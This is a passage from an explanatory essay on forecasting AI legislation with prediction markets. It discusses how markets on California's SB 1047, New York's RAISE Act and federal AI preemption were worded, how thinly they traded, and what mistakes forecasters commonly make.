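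Both federal prices look too high. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* would resolve "yes" even for a law that only penalised states for regulating AI, and Congress could have attached such a measure to a larger bill. Those broad terms justify a price well above 2.5%, the share of AI bills that Congress has enacted since 2015. Polymarket's federal question, which traders priced at 26 to 28 cents, was harder to satisfy because it required real limits on AI systems, such as a ban on releasing certain models. Neither law has passed with only weeks left, though two misses would still be a small sample.

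Few people trade on these questions. Only six had traded in the first RAISE Act market by mid-August 2025, so its 59% was closer to an informal poll of six people than to a market price. SB 1047 attracted more interest. Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill* reports that 519 traders exchanged about $554,000 over it on Polymarket. That is still tiny compared with trading on sport, which made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi, another real-money market, and 37% on Polymarket when Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compared them.

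General claims about the accuracy of prediction markets are therefore weak evidence of their accuracy on legislation. Experts interviewed in KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor's Race?* thought that prices can be informative but are open to inefficiency and manipulation, and a market with a handful of traders is easier to manipulate. If the price on an AI bill differs from the chain's estimate by more than about 15 percentage points, somebody may know something the forecaster has missed, and it is worth spending an hour to find out what.

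The wording of the platforms' questions is often more useful than their prices. Good Judgment Open, where people submit probabilities without betting, set a deadline of 7 February 2026 for *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025). That left time for a bill to reach the governor in late December and be signed in January. A question ending on 31 December would have counted such a bill as a failure.

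### How these forecasts go wrong

People who treat announcements as progress tend never to lower their forecasts. If the chance of a British bill by July 2026 was 45% in July 2024, and the monthly hazard was steady, it should have fallen to about 26% by July 2025 with no bill, because half the time had gone. Ministers talked about a bill throughout that year, and a forecaster who still said 45% at the end of it had let the talk make up for the missing steps. Forecasters can avoid this by recording which step each announcement completes (a consultation, a named slot, a text) and barely changing the forecast in response to an announcement that completes none.

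If a forecaster counts a hollowed-out bill as a success, their record shows a "yes" even though developers have no new duty. Market rules differ sharply on whether such bills count. Manifold's rules for *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* excluded a version so gutted that it did essentially nothing. Its rules for the second RAISE Act market accepted a substantially weakened bill unless it became a fundamentally different one, so a New York law without the release ban still counted. California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose their safety practices but not to run safety tests (Edwards, 2025, *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*). Someone forecasting a testing law for California should therefore have scored SB 53 as a "no".

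A forecaster can correctly predict that a named bill will fail but miss similar rules that pass through another bill. The SB 1047 market also excluded similar bills, so it resolved "no" a year before SB 53 enacted some of the same duties. In Britain, anyone searching only for bills with "artificial intelligence" in the title would have missed the amendment of 19 October. It helps to list pending bills on related subjects at the start and check their amendments every month.

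Overreaction to news shows up as a forecast that jumps and then drifts back. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound, the squares of all the changes in a forecast, added up until the question is settled, should average p(1 − p), where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 8%, that is 0.074. A forecast that rises ten points after a headline and falls back two weeks later, four times over, has a total of 0.08, which is already above that average while the question is still open. One such record could be chance, but a dozen would mean that the forecaster is reading too much into headlines.

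Traders can overreact too. In April 2026 the tracking site Orrery logged at least six separate rises of between 3 and 9.5 points in the Polymarket price for a federal AI safety law, all within about a day and all ending at 26 to 28 cents, so the price must have fallen back between them. The law's prospects in Congress can hardly have changed that often, so a forecaster who copied each move would only have been following the trading.
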